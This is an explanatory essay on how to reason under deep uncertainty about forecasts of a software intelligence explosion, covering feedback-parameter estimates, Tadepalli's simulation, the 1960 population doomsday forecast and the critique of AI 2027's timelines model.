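# How to act under deep, unquantified uncertainty in forecasts of rapid AI growth

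## What do models of explosive AI growth claim, and what is deep uncertainty?

Models of explosive AI growth quantify a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that yields better AI systems, and the better systems do more of that research or do it faster. Under some conditions, each improvement then arrives sooner than the one before. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind that comes from AI research on software alone, while computing hardware and human staff stay fixed. Modellers disagree about whether one will happen, and much of the disagreement is about a few quantities that nobody has measured well. Meanwhile, companies and governments have to make decisions under what is usually called deep uncertainty. Roughly, this means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to feed into it or the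 value of the outcomes.

Part of the loop already exists. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Writing code is only part of research, though. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude from a rough calculation that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

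### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, long before today's AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Many later quotations drop that condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century,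 according to a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

The word "unquestionably" is the weak point in Good's argument. He gives a reason to think that the machine could design a better one, but no reason to think that the improvements will stay large or come quickly. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better successor, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point in economists' terms, noting that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the feedback loop. So whether Good was right depends on how fast the returns diminish.

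### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year. What happens next depends on the kind of growth.

| Level | Linear: time taken | Exponential: time taken | Hyperbolic: time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 7 years | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 16 | 15 years | 4 years | 1.875 years |
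| 1,024 | 1,023 years | 10 years | 1.998 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so the doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the doublings together take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so the curve passes every finite level before the end of the second year. Mathematicians call the date at which it becomes infinite a finite-time singularity.

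A single equation covers all of these. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the speed at which a quantity A grows as a constant times A raised to some power. With a power of 0 growth is linear; with a power of 1 it is exponential; with any power above 1 it is hyperbolic, and there is a singularity. (Ord uses the letter r for this power. Most other papers use r for a different quantity, which comes in below.)

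Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He treats the singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that some unmodelled effect must take over before that date. A hyperbolic model's forecast applies only to the period before the breakdown, but growth in that period can be enormous even if the period is short. In the table, the rise from 16 to 1,024 takes about six weeks.

### The idea production function

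Most current models of the loop borrow an equation from the economics of innovation, the idea production function, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, it reads

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers who work at the same time. In Jones's original version it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. If β is above zero and the number of human researchers stays fixed, A keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls, so progress is slower than exponential.

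When AI supplies the research labour, software quality determines the size of the workforce. If AI can do all of the research and the hardware is fixed, software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

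Modellers usually state this condition in terms of the ratio r = λ/β, called the feedback parameter. If research labour E grows at a steady percentage rate, A^β eventually rises in proportion to E^λ, where A is software quality. Cumulative research input doubles whenever E does, so each doubling of that input brings r doublings of software quality. If each doubling of software quality also doubles research labour, growth is explosive when r is above 1, exponential when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1.

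Two invented cases show how much the forecast depends on r. Both use the same equation and start with a doubling of A that takes one year. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the singularity comes about 3.4 years after the start. If the two values are swapped, then r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and the tenth alone takes almost 23 years. Chan and colleagues use central estimates from the literature that imply each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, with a wide margin of error.

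The step that closes the loop, E proportional to A, is natural when A stands for efficiency, meaning the number of automated researchers that a given stock of chips can run. It is less natural when progress means cleverer systems instead of more of them, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" in that case. Ord adds that this sort of model describes an explosion of labour, and that the growth in intelligence Good had in mind remains to be modelled. He thinks the simpler model may still serve as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also spend their effort on becoming more intelligent.

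### The population forecast of 1960

A forecast of hyperbolic growth has failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Von Foerster and his co-authors made a feedback argument that a larger human population might grow faster per head, because people can talk, form coalitions, share techniques and in effect act as a team against nature. The standard model of the time had population growth slowing as numbers rose, because animals in a crowded environment compete for food. They expressed their argument as an equation and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted curve put world population at about 179 billion divided by the number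 of years left until the singularity (strictly, by that number to the power 0.99). The data typically deviated from the curve by 7%. The fitted date for the singularity was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that some commentators took the work as a tongue-in-cheek reply to the population fears of the day.

For three decades the curve fit new data well. Umpleby's 1987 paper was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve at the half-way point in 1994, while IBTimes UK says it began to lag around 1993. One year before the singularity, the fitted formula gives 179 billion people. The United Nations projects that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, according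 to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

Origo argues that better medicine, hygiene and food supply had driven the growth by keeping more children alive, and that the model failed because families chose to have fewer children as mortality fell, especially with contraception and city life. In the model's terms, a larger and more capable population stopped turning its advantages into more people. No one could have seen this in the 24 data points, because they predate the change.

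A good fit to the past does not validate an extrapolation, partly because different curves can fit the same data. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on the physics blog rf.mokslasplius.lt, suggests moving the singularity to about 2100 and changing the exponent to 1.17, which also gives a reasonably good match. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds slow exponential growth at first, with hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 and a singularity in 2030. The 1960 paper's margin of error, five and a half years, reflected how well the data pinned down the date if the curve was a hyperbola, and made no allowance for the chance that growth would stop being hyperbolic.

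Feedback models are not necessarily wrong as a class. Ord points to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that the population growth rate had been about proportional to population size over roughly the last million years. If that is right, the feedback lasted for a very long time and ended when one link in it failed. That is a reason to examine closely the corresponding link in the software case, from better software to more research, but it does not show that this link will break, or when. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) open *The Singularity Has a Distribution* with the 1960 forecast because, they observe, hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software.

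The 1960 paper also proposed a way out, which was to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. IBTimes UK reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. The forecast was conditional on no such fall, so its condition no longer holds.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The doomsday paper quantified its parameter uncertainty but not its structural uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the right values to put into a given equation, such as the date and exponent of the hyperbola. Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the equation has the right form, and in 1960 an older model of slowing growth already offered an alternative. AI models involve both kinds of uncertainty. The value of r is a parameter. Whether an equation that omits data and the computing power for experiments can describe AI research at all is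 a structural question, which a more precise estimate of r cannot answer.

A second distinction, between risk and uncertainty, comes from the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the probabilities are known or can be worked out, as with a roulette wheel, or with house fires when an insurer has records of them. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, there is no such basis for probabilities, often because the case is too unlike other cases to be grouped with them. An intelligence explosion would be the first, so its probability can't be estimated from the frequency of past ones.

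Deep uncertainty is similar to Knight's notion but broader. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, did much to establish the term. Drawing on their work, Helgeson (2018) describes it in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* as a condition in which decision makers lack complete information about, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of key contingencies, the actions open to them, the outcomes of those actions, or the value of those outcomes. A minister therefore faces deep uncertainty even when each adviser is quite certain, if the advisers contradict one another.

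Helgeson explains deep uncertainty using a decision table, in which each row is an action, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell is the result of that action in that world. Orthodox decision theory assigns a probability to every column and a value to every cell, then recommends the action with the highest expected value. Economists usually model Knightian uncertainty as a table without the probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, people may dispute the table itself. A government considering a limit on automated AI research might draw one column for r above 1 and one for r below 1, with no agreed probability for either. Its advisers may doubt that r is the right way to divide the possibilities or that the limit would work, and they may disagree about how to weigh a delayed medical cure against a loss of human control.

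We need to establish whether forecasts of explosive AI growth really leave us in deep uncertainty. If the models and data can supply a well-founded probability, much of the problem becomes ordinary risk. The first question is therefore how much knowledge these forecasts contain. If they contain little, the second is what a person, a company or a government should do.

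## How much does the forecast change when the feedback parameter changes?

In the standard model, the singularity comes about seven months after AI takes over all AI research if the feedback parameter r is 1.9, and more than five years after if r is 1.1. If r is 0.9, there is no explosion. Published central estimates of r run from 0.83 to 1.89, so the forecast depends largely on which estimate is used.

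### The date of the singularity

When AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, software quality A follows the equation

dA/dt = c × A^(1+e)

Here c is a constant and e = β(r − 1) = λ − β. The percentage growth rate of A is therefore G = c × A^e, with starting value g. When r is above 1, e is positive.

The easiest way to find the date is to follow 1/G, which is a length of time, about 1.4 times the current doubling time. Whenever A rises by 1%, G rises by about e%. Since A grows at the rate G, G itself grows at the rate e × G, and a little calculus shows that 1/G then falls at the constant speed e. It starts at 1/g, so it reaches zero after a time

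T = 1/(e × g)

At that moment the growth rate is infinite, and the model has its finite-time singularity.

Li and colleagues illustrate the formula with values from Chan and colleagues: λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.386 and e is 0.39. They start with software improving fast enough to double every 4.5 months, so g is 0.154 per month. 1/G therefore starts at 6.5 months, falls by 0.39 months each month, and reaches zero after 16.65 months. They present this as an illustration of their theorems, not a forecast.

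Nobody expects growth to become infinite, but the singularity date is still informative because progress is already ten times as fast as at the start when 1/G has fallen to a tenth of its initial value. That happens 90% of the way to the singularity, or after 15 months in this example. Chan and colleagues get about 17 months for a slightly more than tenfold acceleration because they interpret "4.5 months" differently. They take it as the actual length of the first doubling and add up nine doublings, each 0.76 times as long as the one before. Li and colleagues take it as the doubling time that the starting growth rate would give if it stayed constant. On Chan and colleagues' reading, the singularity falls at 19 months.

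The formula contains r only in the form r − 1, so the date is far more sensitive to r near the threshold of 1 than well above it. If an estimate of r may be off by 0.03 in either direction, an estimate of 1.89 puts the date 7.0 to 7.5 months away, while an estimate of 1.07 puts it five to thirteen years away.

Errors in g and β have a simpler effect. Halving either doubles the time to every date. Both values are uncertain. Full automation might raise the starting rate, for example, since Chan and colleagues think it could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who work on frontier AI today. The formula also assumes that each improvement contributes to research immediately, with no delay for training or deployment.

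### Published estimates of r

AI research has never been fully automated, so nobody has observed r under those conditions. Researchers estimate it from past data by comparing how fast software in a field became more efficient with how fast research effort in that field grew.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the main estimates of the feedback parameter. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision (AI that interprets images). Davidson and Houlden (2025) also used computer vision and got 1.2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess and got 0.83. Eth and Davidson (2025) gave a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli's own estimate, 1.07, is based mainly on the cost of running AI models, while earlier estimates for AI software used the cost of training them.

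The table shows the formula's results for each central value, with g held at 0.154 and β at 1.01. The last two columns are calculations, not forecasts that anyone has made.

| Central estimate of r | Measured on | Published range | Months to the singularity | Doublings of software quality before progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill) | Language models | 1.07–3.21 | 7 | 4 |
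| 1.386 (Chan and colleagues) | Central values from the literature | 0.73–2.09, for one estimate they cite | 17 | 9 |
| 1.26 (Ho and Whitfill) | Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 | 25 | 13 |
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden) | Computer vision | 0.4–3.6 | 32 | 16 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 0.45–2.52 | 92 | 47 |
| 0.83 (Erdil and colleagues) | Computer chess | 0.53–1.12 | No explosion | Never |

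With the chess value, 1/G rises instead of falling, and after five years progress has slowed to about 39% of its starting speed.

The published ranges are even wider than the spread of central values. Language models are the closest of these fields to the research that an explosion would involve, and the two ends of their range put the explosion three months and almost eight years away. Theirs is the only range in the table that lies wholly above 1, and all the others include values that produce no explosion.

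I would trust the formula least where it gives the latest dates, because those forecasts require far more software improvement. For the 92-month forecast, with r at 1.07, software quality has to double 47 times before progress is ten times faster. That is an improvement by a factor of about 140 trillion, and r has to stay above 1 throughout. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. For the 7-month forecast, with r at 1.89, an improvement by a factor of about 13 is enough, so there is much less opportunity for something to go wrong on the way.

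According to a Chinese press account, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Chan and colleagues put the central estimates at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on work in three subfields of AI research. That range excludes the chess estimate, the only one in Tadepalli's list with a central value below 1. The omission is defensible because chess programs are not much like today's AI systems, but computer vision is an imperfect stand-in too. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* reports that Chan and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

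### What a single estimate hides

Suppose we know only that e lies between 0 and 0.78, and we treat every value in that range as equally likely. The middle value is 0.39, so the median forecast is again about 17 months. The median alone therefore doesn't show the effect of adding this uncertainty.

The chance that the singularity takes longer than t months is 8.3/t, for any t above 8.3. It takes more than five years in about 14% of cases, more than ten years in 7%, and more than 69 years in 1%.

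The average date is infinite. The range of e can be split into infinitely many pieces, each half as wide as the last. Values between 0.39 and 0.78 add about 5.8 months to the average. Values between 0.195 and 0.39 are half as likely, but their dates are twice as late, so they also add about 5.8 months. Every later piece adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

These results don't require a uniform distribution. Li and colleagues prove that, for large t, the chance of waiting longer than t shrinks in proportion to 1/t whenever the distribution of e gives some weight to values near zero (formally, when its density at zero is continuous and positive). The expected waiting time is then infinite, even if we count only cases where an explosion is certain. The shape of the distribution elsewhere affects only the constant of proportionality, which was 8.3 months in the calculation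 above.

Li and colleagues also work through a more realistic case, using one of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, which has a 90% interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094. (To two decimals, this matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision.) Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to that interval gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. Among the cases above 1, the median time is 17.3 months, 15% take more than five years and 7.4% take more than ten.

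Those figures leave out the other 26% of cases, in which there is no singularity. If we include them, half of all cases have a singularity within about 27 months, while about 31% take more than ten years or never have one. "About 17 months" and "a one-in-three chance of nothing within ten years" are both fair descriptions of the same distribution, but either one alone would mislead a reader. Li and colleagues add that their numbers confirm the calculation under this distribution but are not evidence that the distribution is right.

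An infinite average is a bad summary here, because an explosion can still be likely soon. The same distribution gives a 63% chance of a singularity within five years. A minister can use that probability but not an infinite expected date. The very late dates are also the least believable part of the distribution. When e is 0.01, software quality has to double 332 times before progress is ten times faster, and it would surely hit physical limits first. Such cases are better counted with those in which no explosion happens.

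What if someone did know r exactly? Li and colleagues examine this too, by replacing the smooth growth curve with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Randomness of this kind leaves the threshold at r = 1 but spreads out the date. With r at 1.386, the spread depends on how large the ideas are:

| Each idea multiplies software quality by | 5% of singularities come before | 95% come before |
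|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 15.5 months | 17.9 months |
| 2 | 9.7 months | 31.9 months |
| 10 | 6.9 months | 57.0 months |

Chance variation in when improvements arrive averages out if progress consists of many small ones. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the date remains uncertain by years even when the feedback parameter r is known exactly. Even then, the probability of a very long wait due to chance falls exponentially with time t, far faster than the 1/t decline produced by uncertainty about r, so the extreme delays come from uncertainty about r rather than from chance.

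### Two conditions instead of one

The standard model assumes that only the total amount of research labour matters, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is the research output AI gets from a unit of computing power on those tasks.

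In his model the numbers of human researchers and of chips stay fixed. Research requires many kinds of task, and more of one makes up only partly for a shortage of another. A software intelligence explosion then needs two things at once:

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The exponents λ and β have the same roles as before. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. It is 0 if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and Tadepalli keeps it below 1.

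Making AI more efficient without making it more capable cannot keep research accelerating, because humans still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, research output cannot exceed about 370 times what the humans could produce alone. With σ at 0, the limit is ten times. To keep research accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more of the remaining tasks, fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

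If ideas get harder to find, gains in capability cannot keep progress going at a constant percentage rate without gains in efficiency. When AI learns to do more kinds of task but needs as much computing power as before, the same chips have to cover more work, so the number of automated researchers does not grow. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because a fixed population of researchers, human or artificial, cannot sustain that rate.

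So the lower of the two returns determines the long-run result. If both are above 1, the model has a finite-time singularity even though AI never takes over every task. It has an advantage over models that begin with full automation, because we can try to measure the speed of automation now. The 92 months in the table above come from putting Tadepalli's 1.07 into the formula for full automation, so they are not a result of his own model.

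### Six inputs and 200,000 draws

Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio of growth rates. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. For the capability returns, he starts with the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that it completes with a 50% success rate. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to its horizon and none beyond it. If we know how research work is divided among tasks of different lengths, we can then convert a longer horizon into a larger automated share of research.

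This takes six inputs. The first three are continuous growth rates per year, so that 0.92 means multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four studies of the computing power needed for a fixed performance |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022 |
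| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's results since 2023 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A study that separates software from added computing power |
| Tail index (higher if long tasks make up less of the work) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Completion times for METR's tasks and for real programming work |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Mostly values from other models |

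At the central values, the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold. The capability returns are well above it, at 3.45, because with a tail index of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

Tadepalli then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. The middle 95% of values ran from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56% of draws, and capability passed its own in 85%. Both passed, giving an explosion, in 49% of draws. Only capability passed in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%.

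He also calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens comes from each input. Learning only the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of it on average, and learning the other five inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli considers this result, and the finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, more important than the 49%.

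### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli states that the 49% is "not the probability" of an explosion. It is the share of simulation draws in which one occurred, and it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The share is therefore not evidence about AI in the way that the frequency of sixes in many throws is evidence about a die. Drawing 200,000 times instead of 2,000 makes the share more precise but adds no information about AI. Whether a person may still adopt such a share as a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a number, is a separate question.

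The efficiency input shows how much the inputs depend on the forecaster's choices. Tadepalli combined four estimates of its growth rate. The first, 1.17, came from the falling price of getting a fixed score from openly available models on a test of graduate-level science questions, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Studies of the computing power needed for training gave 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for image classifiers. The last estimate, 0.09, counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale. He gave the first estimate half the weight and the others a sixth each, reasoning sensibly that the first measures the right thing, though over a short period and for a few models.

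If he had weighted all four estimates equally, the combined rate would have been 0.79 and the efficiency returns 0.92, which is below the threshold. If he had dropped the lowest estimate and kept the other weights in proportion, the returns would have been 1.26. Neither change uses new data. His range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the lowest of his four estimates because he based its width on the uncertainty within each study, not on the disagreement between studies.

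The choice of what to count as research effort matters even more. Tadepalli used staff growth at the leading AI companies. If we also count computing power for experiments, as Ho and Whitfill do in one version, effort grows at 1.15 a year and the efficiency returns fall to 0.80. Tadepalli also mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that figure would put the returns above 4. He has good reasons to prefer the leading companies, but it is uncomfortable that the definition of research effort can change the answer from a clear no to an emphatic yes.

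The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns depends heavily on two uncertain inputs, the tail index and σ. The tail index comes from only 15 tasks, which took people between 4 and 18.5 hours each. Including tasks that took as little as one hour lowers the index to 0.52 and the estimate to about 1.4. Tadepalli says that no estimate of σ exists, and setting it to 0 also lowers capability returns to about 1.4. Either change alone leaves capability returns above their threshold, but making both lowers them to about 0.5, which is below it.

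The simulation also treats the six inputs as independent, and the growth rates come from different periods. The staff figures, for example, begin in late 2022, while the price data cover April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could hold back an explosion. The simulation also omits AI that is better than the best humans at choosing research directions, which could drive an explosion and features prominently in the AI 2027 forecast. The 49% therefore reflects uncertainty about the values of the inputs but not about the structure of the model.

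## What did critics find in AI 2027 and similar forecasts, and what did the authors reply?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading AI company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent before the year ends. The group also published a numerical model of when AI would surpass human programmers. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of that model. The forecasters agreed that he had found mistakes, paid him $500 and changed their code. They did not accept his view that nobody should base life decisions on a model of this kind.

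### How the timelines model works

In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and their co-forecasters estimate when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods takes METR's time horizon, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, and extrapolates it from 15 minutes in early 2025 until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that threshold at tasks that take a person ten years, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

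The simulation chose a growth curve at random for each run. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance to growth slower than exponential. Most of the other runs used steady doubling.

The program then allowed for AI's help with research. By Lifland's figures, AI already made research progress go about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, and would make it go 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. So progress sped up in calendar time even in the "exponential" runs, and the forecasters added a note about this after titotal complained about the label.

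With Lifland's inputs, the simple method gave a median date of August 2027, and the more complex one gave December 2028. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* reports that all the forecasters gave 2027 a substantial chance.

### Shrinking doublings

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on. Infinitely many of them take a total of 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the curve goes to infinity at that point (a finite-time singularity), whatever the starting horizon. The total is 90 months with a reduction of 5% and 30 months with 15%.

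The forecast requires a long time horizon, but not an infinite one. Jurkovic sets the threshold at about 250 working hours, and Lifland at about 20,000. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach these thresholds from a horizon of 15 minutes, assuming AI does not speed up research.

| Reduction per doubling | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
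| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time stays constant, but less than eight if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With shrinking doubling times, the forecast date therefore hardly depends on how capable an AI must be to replace the best programmers, which is one of the hardest questions in the forecast.

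### Fixed inputs and the starting point

Most of the inputs had ranges, such as an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the length of the first doubling. But titotal correctly noticed that the original version gave two inputs fixed values, the 15-minute start and the 10% reduction.

He called the reduction one of the most influential inputs in the model. The table supports his claim, since raising the reduction from 5% to 15% brings Lifland's threshold 23 months closer, but the length of the first doubling matters more. With a 10% reduction, the threshold is 20 months away at one end of the range for that length and 74 months away at the other. Lifland gave the reduction a range in a June 2025 update.

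A stranger problem is how weakly the result depends on the starting horizon. If the horizon starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and nothing else changes, it is 60 billion times shorter but still reaches 250 hours in just under 45 months instead of 29. A Reddit user tried this in the full simulation and found that the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median was 2035.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. The forecasters tie doubling time to AI capability, not to the calendar date, so a less capable AI's horizon would double more slowly. On the 10% curve, extended back to a horizon of one millisecond, the first doubling takes three years and AI needs about 26 years to reach a horizon of 15 minutes.

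This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. It also supports their claim that a range for the starting horizon would have changed little. If the true horizon in early 2025 was 7.5 minutes, the forecast needs one extra doubling, which takes five months. But the answer makes the forecast depend even more on the current doubling time, which is estimated from a handful of recent models. METR's longer record suggested about seven months. If the first doubling takes that long, a 10% reduction per doubling puts the singularity at 70 months instead of 45.

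### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the equations back in time to see whether they matched the past. They implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, by his calculation, while Jurkovic himself had guessed that AI tools added 3% to 30%. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements poorly.

The forecasters traced both problems mainly to a bug. Their program filled in research speeds between 1.1 and 8.5 times normal in equal percentage steps, which put the halfway speed at about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply those steps only to the part above 1, the speed-up that AI adds. That part grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so the halfway speed should have been about 1.9. When extended back in time, the faulty version gave speeds below 1, which implied that early AI tools had slowed research down.

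Fixing this bug alone moved the median date back nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit worse. The forecasters admit that the better fit was largely luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi thinks titotal demands too close a match to past data in several places. His objection is reasonable where the early measurements are doubtful, and the forecasters give little weight to AI models before GPT-3.5 for that reason. The objection would not have excused the research speeds, which contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs.

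A good fit to the data would have done little to show which forecast was right either. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data almost equally well. One predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicts a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data to trust. They put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

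The bug was in one program, but this last objection applies to anyone who extrapolates from the same few points, including those who forecast steady doubling or that progress will soon level off.

### Reasons for expecting shorter doublings

If we can't tell from the data which curve is right, the case for shrinking doubling times must rest on other arguments. To support it, the forecasters had argued that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

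The forecasters' main argument is that an AI much more capable than people would have an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so at some point the doublings must start to take less time. The critic titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, because it seems to require tasks that take a person forever. But the forecasters define the horizon relative to people. An AI has an infinite horizon if it can do whatever people can do, however long they need, at the required success rate and cost.

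That definition removes the absurdity, but the argument still doesn't show when the doublings start to shrink or that each shrinks by the same fraction. If they start to shrink only at horizons of several years, that is too late to matter for Jurkovic's threshold.

The other argument is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Someone who can plan and correct a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year project. titotal doubts this is true of AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects. He also overstates the claim he is attacking when he says a 10% reduction makes the step from one month to two 60% easier than the step from one day to two. The reduction makes that step about 60% as hard, or 40% easier.

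Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various steps were before working out what his estimates implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. He kept a constant reduction, now 8%, because he found no better curve that was equally simple, though by his own judgement this one speeds up too much early on and too little later. The forecasters now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, but that view still rests mostly on judgement.

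### Did the simulation give false authority?

The more complex method was meant to start from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on these tasks to estimate when AI would match the best human. titotal found that the simulation never used the fitted date and instead used dates that each forecaster had entered. The forecasters replied that the fit had informed their judgement and that their write-up included the dates they used. titotal had at first said that the write-up left these dates out, and he corrected this. The forecasters agreed that the write-up was unclear, and later dropped RE-Bench from the model.

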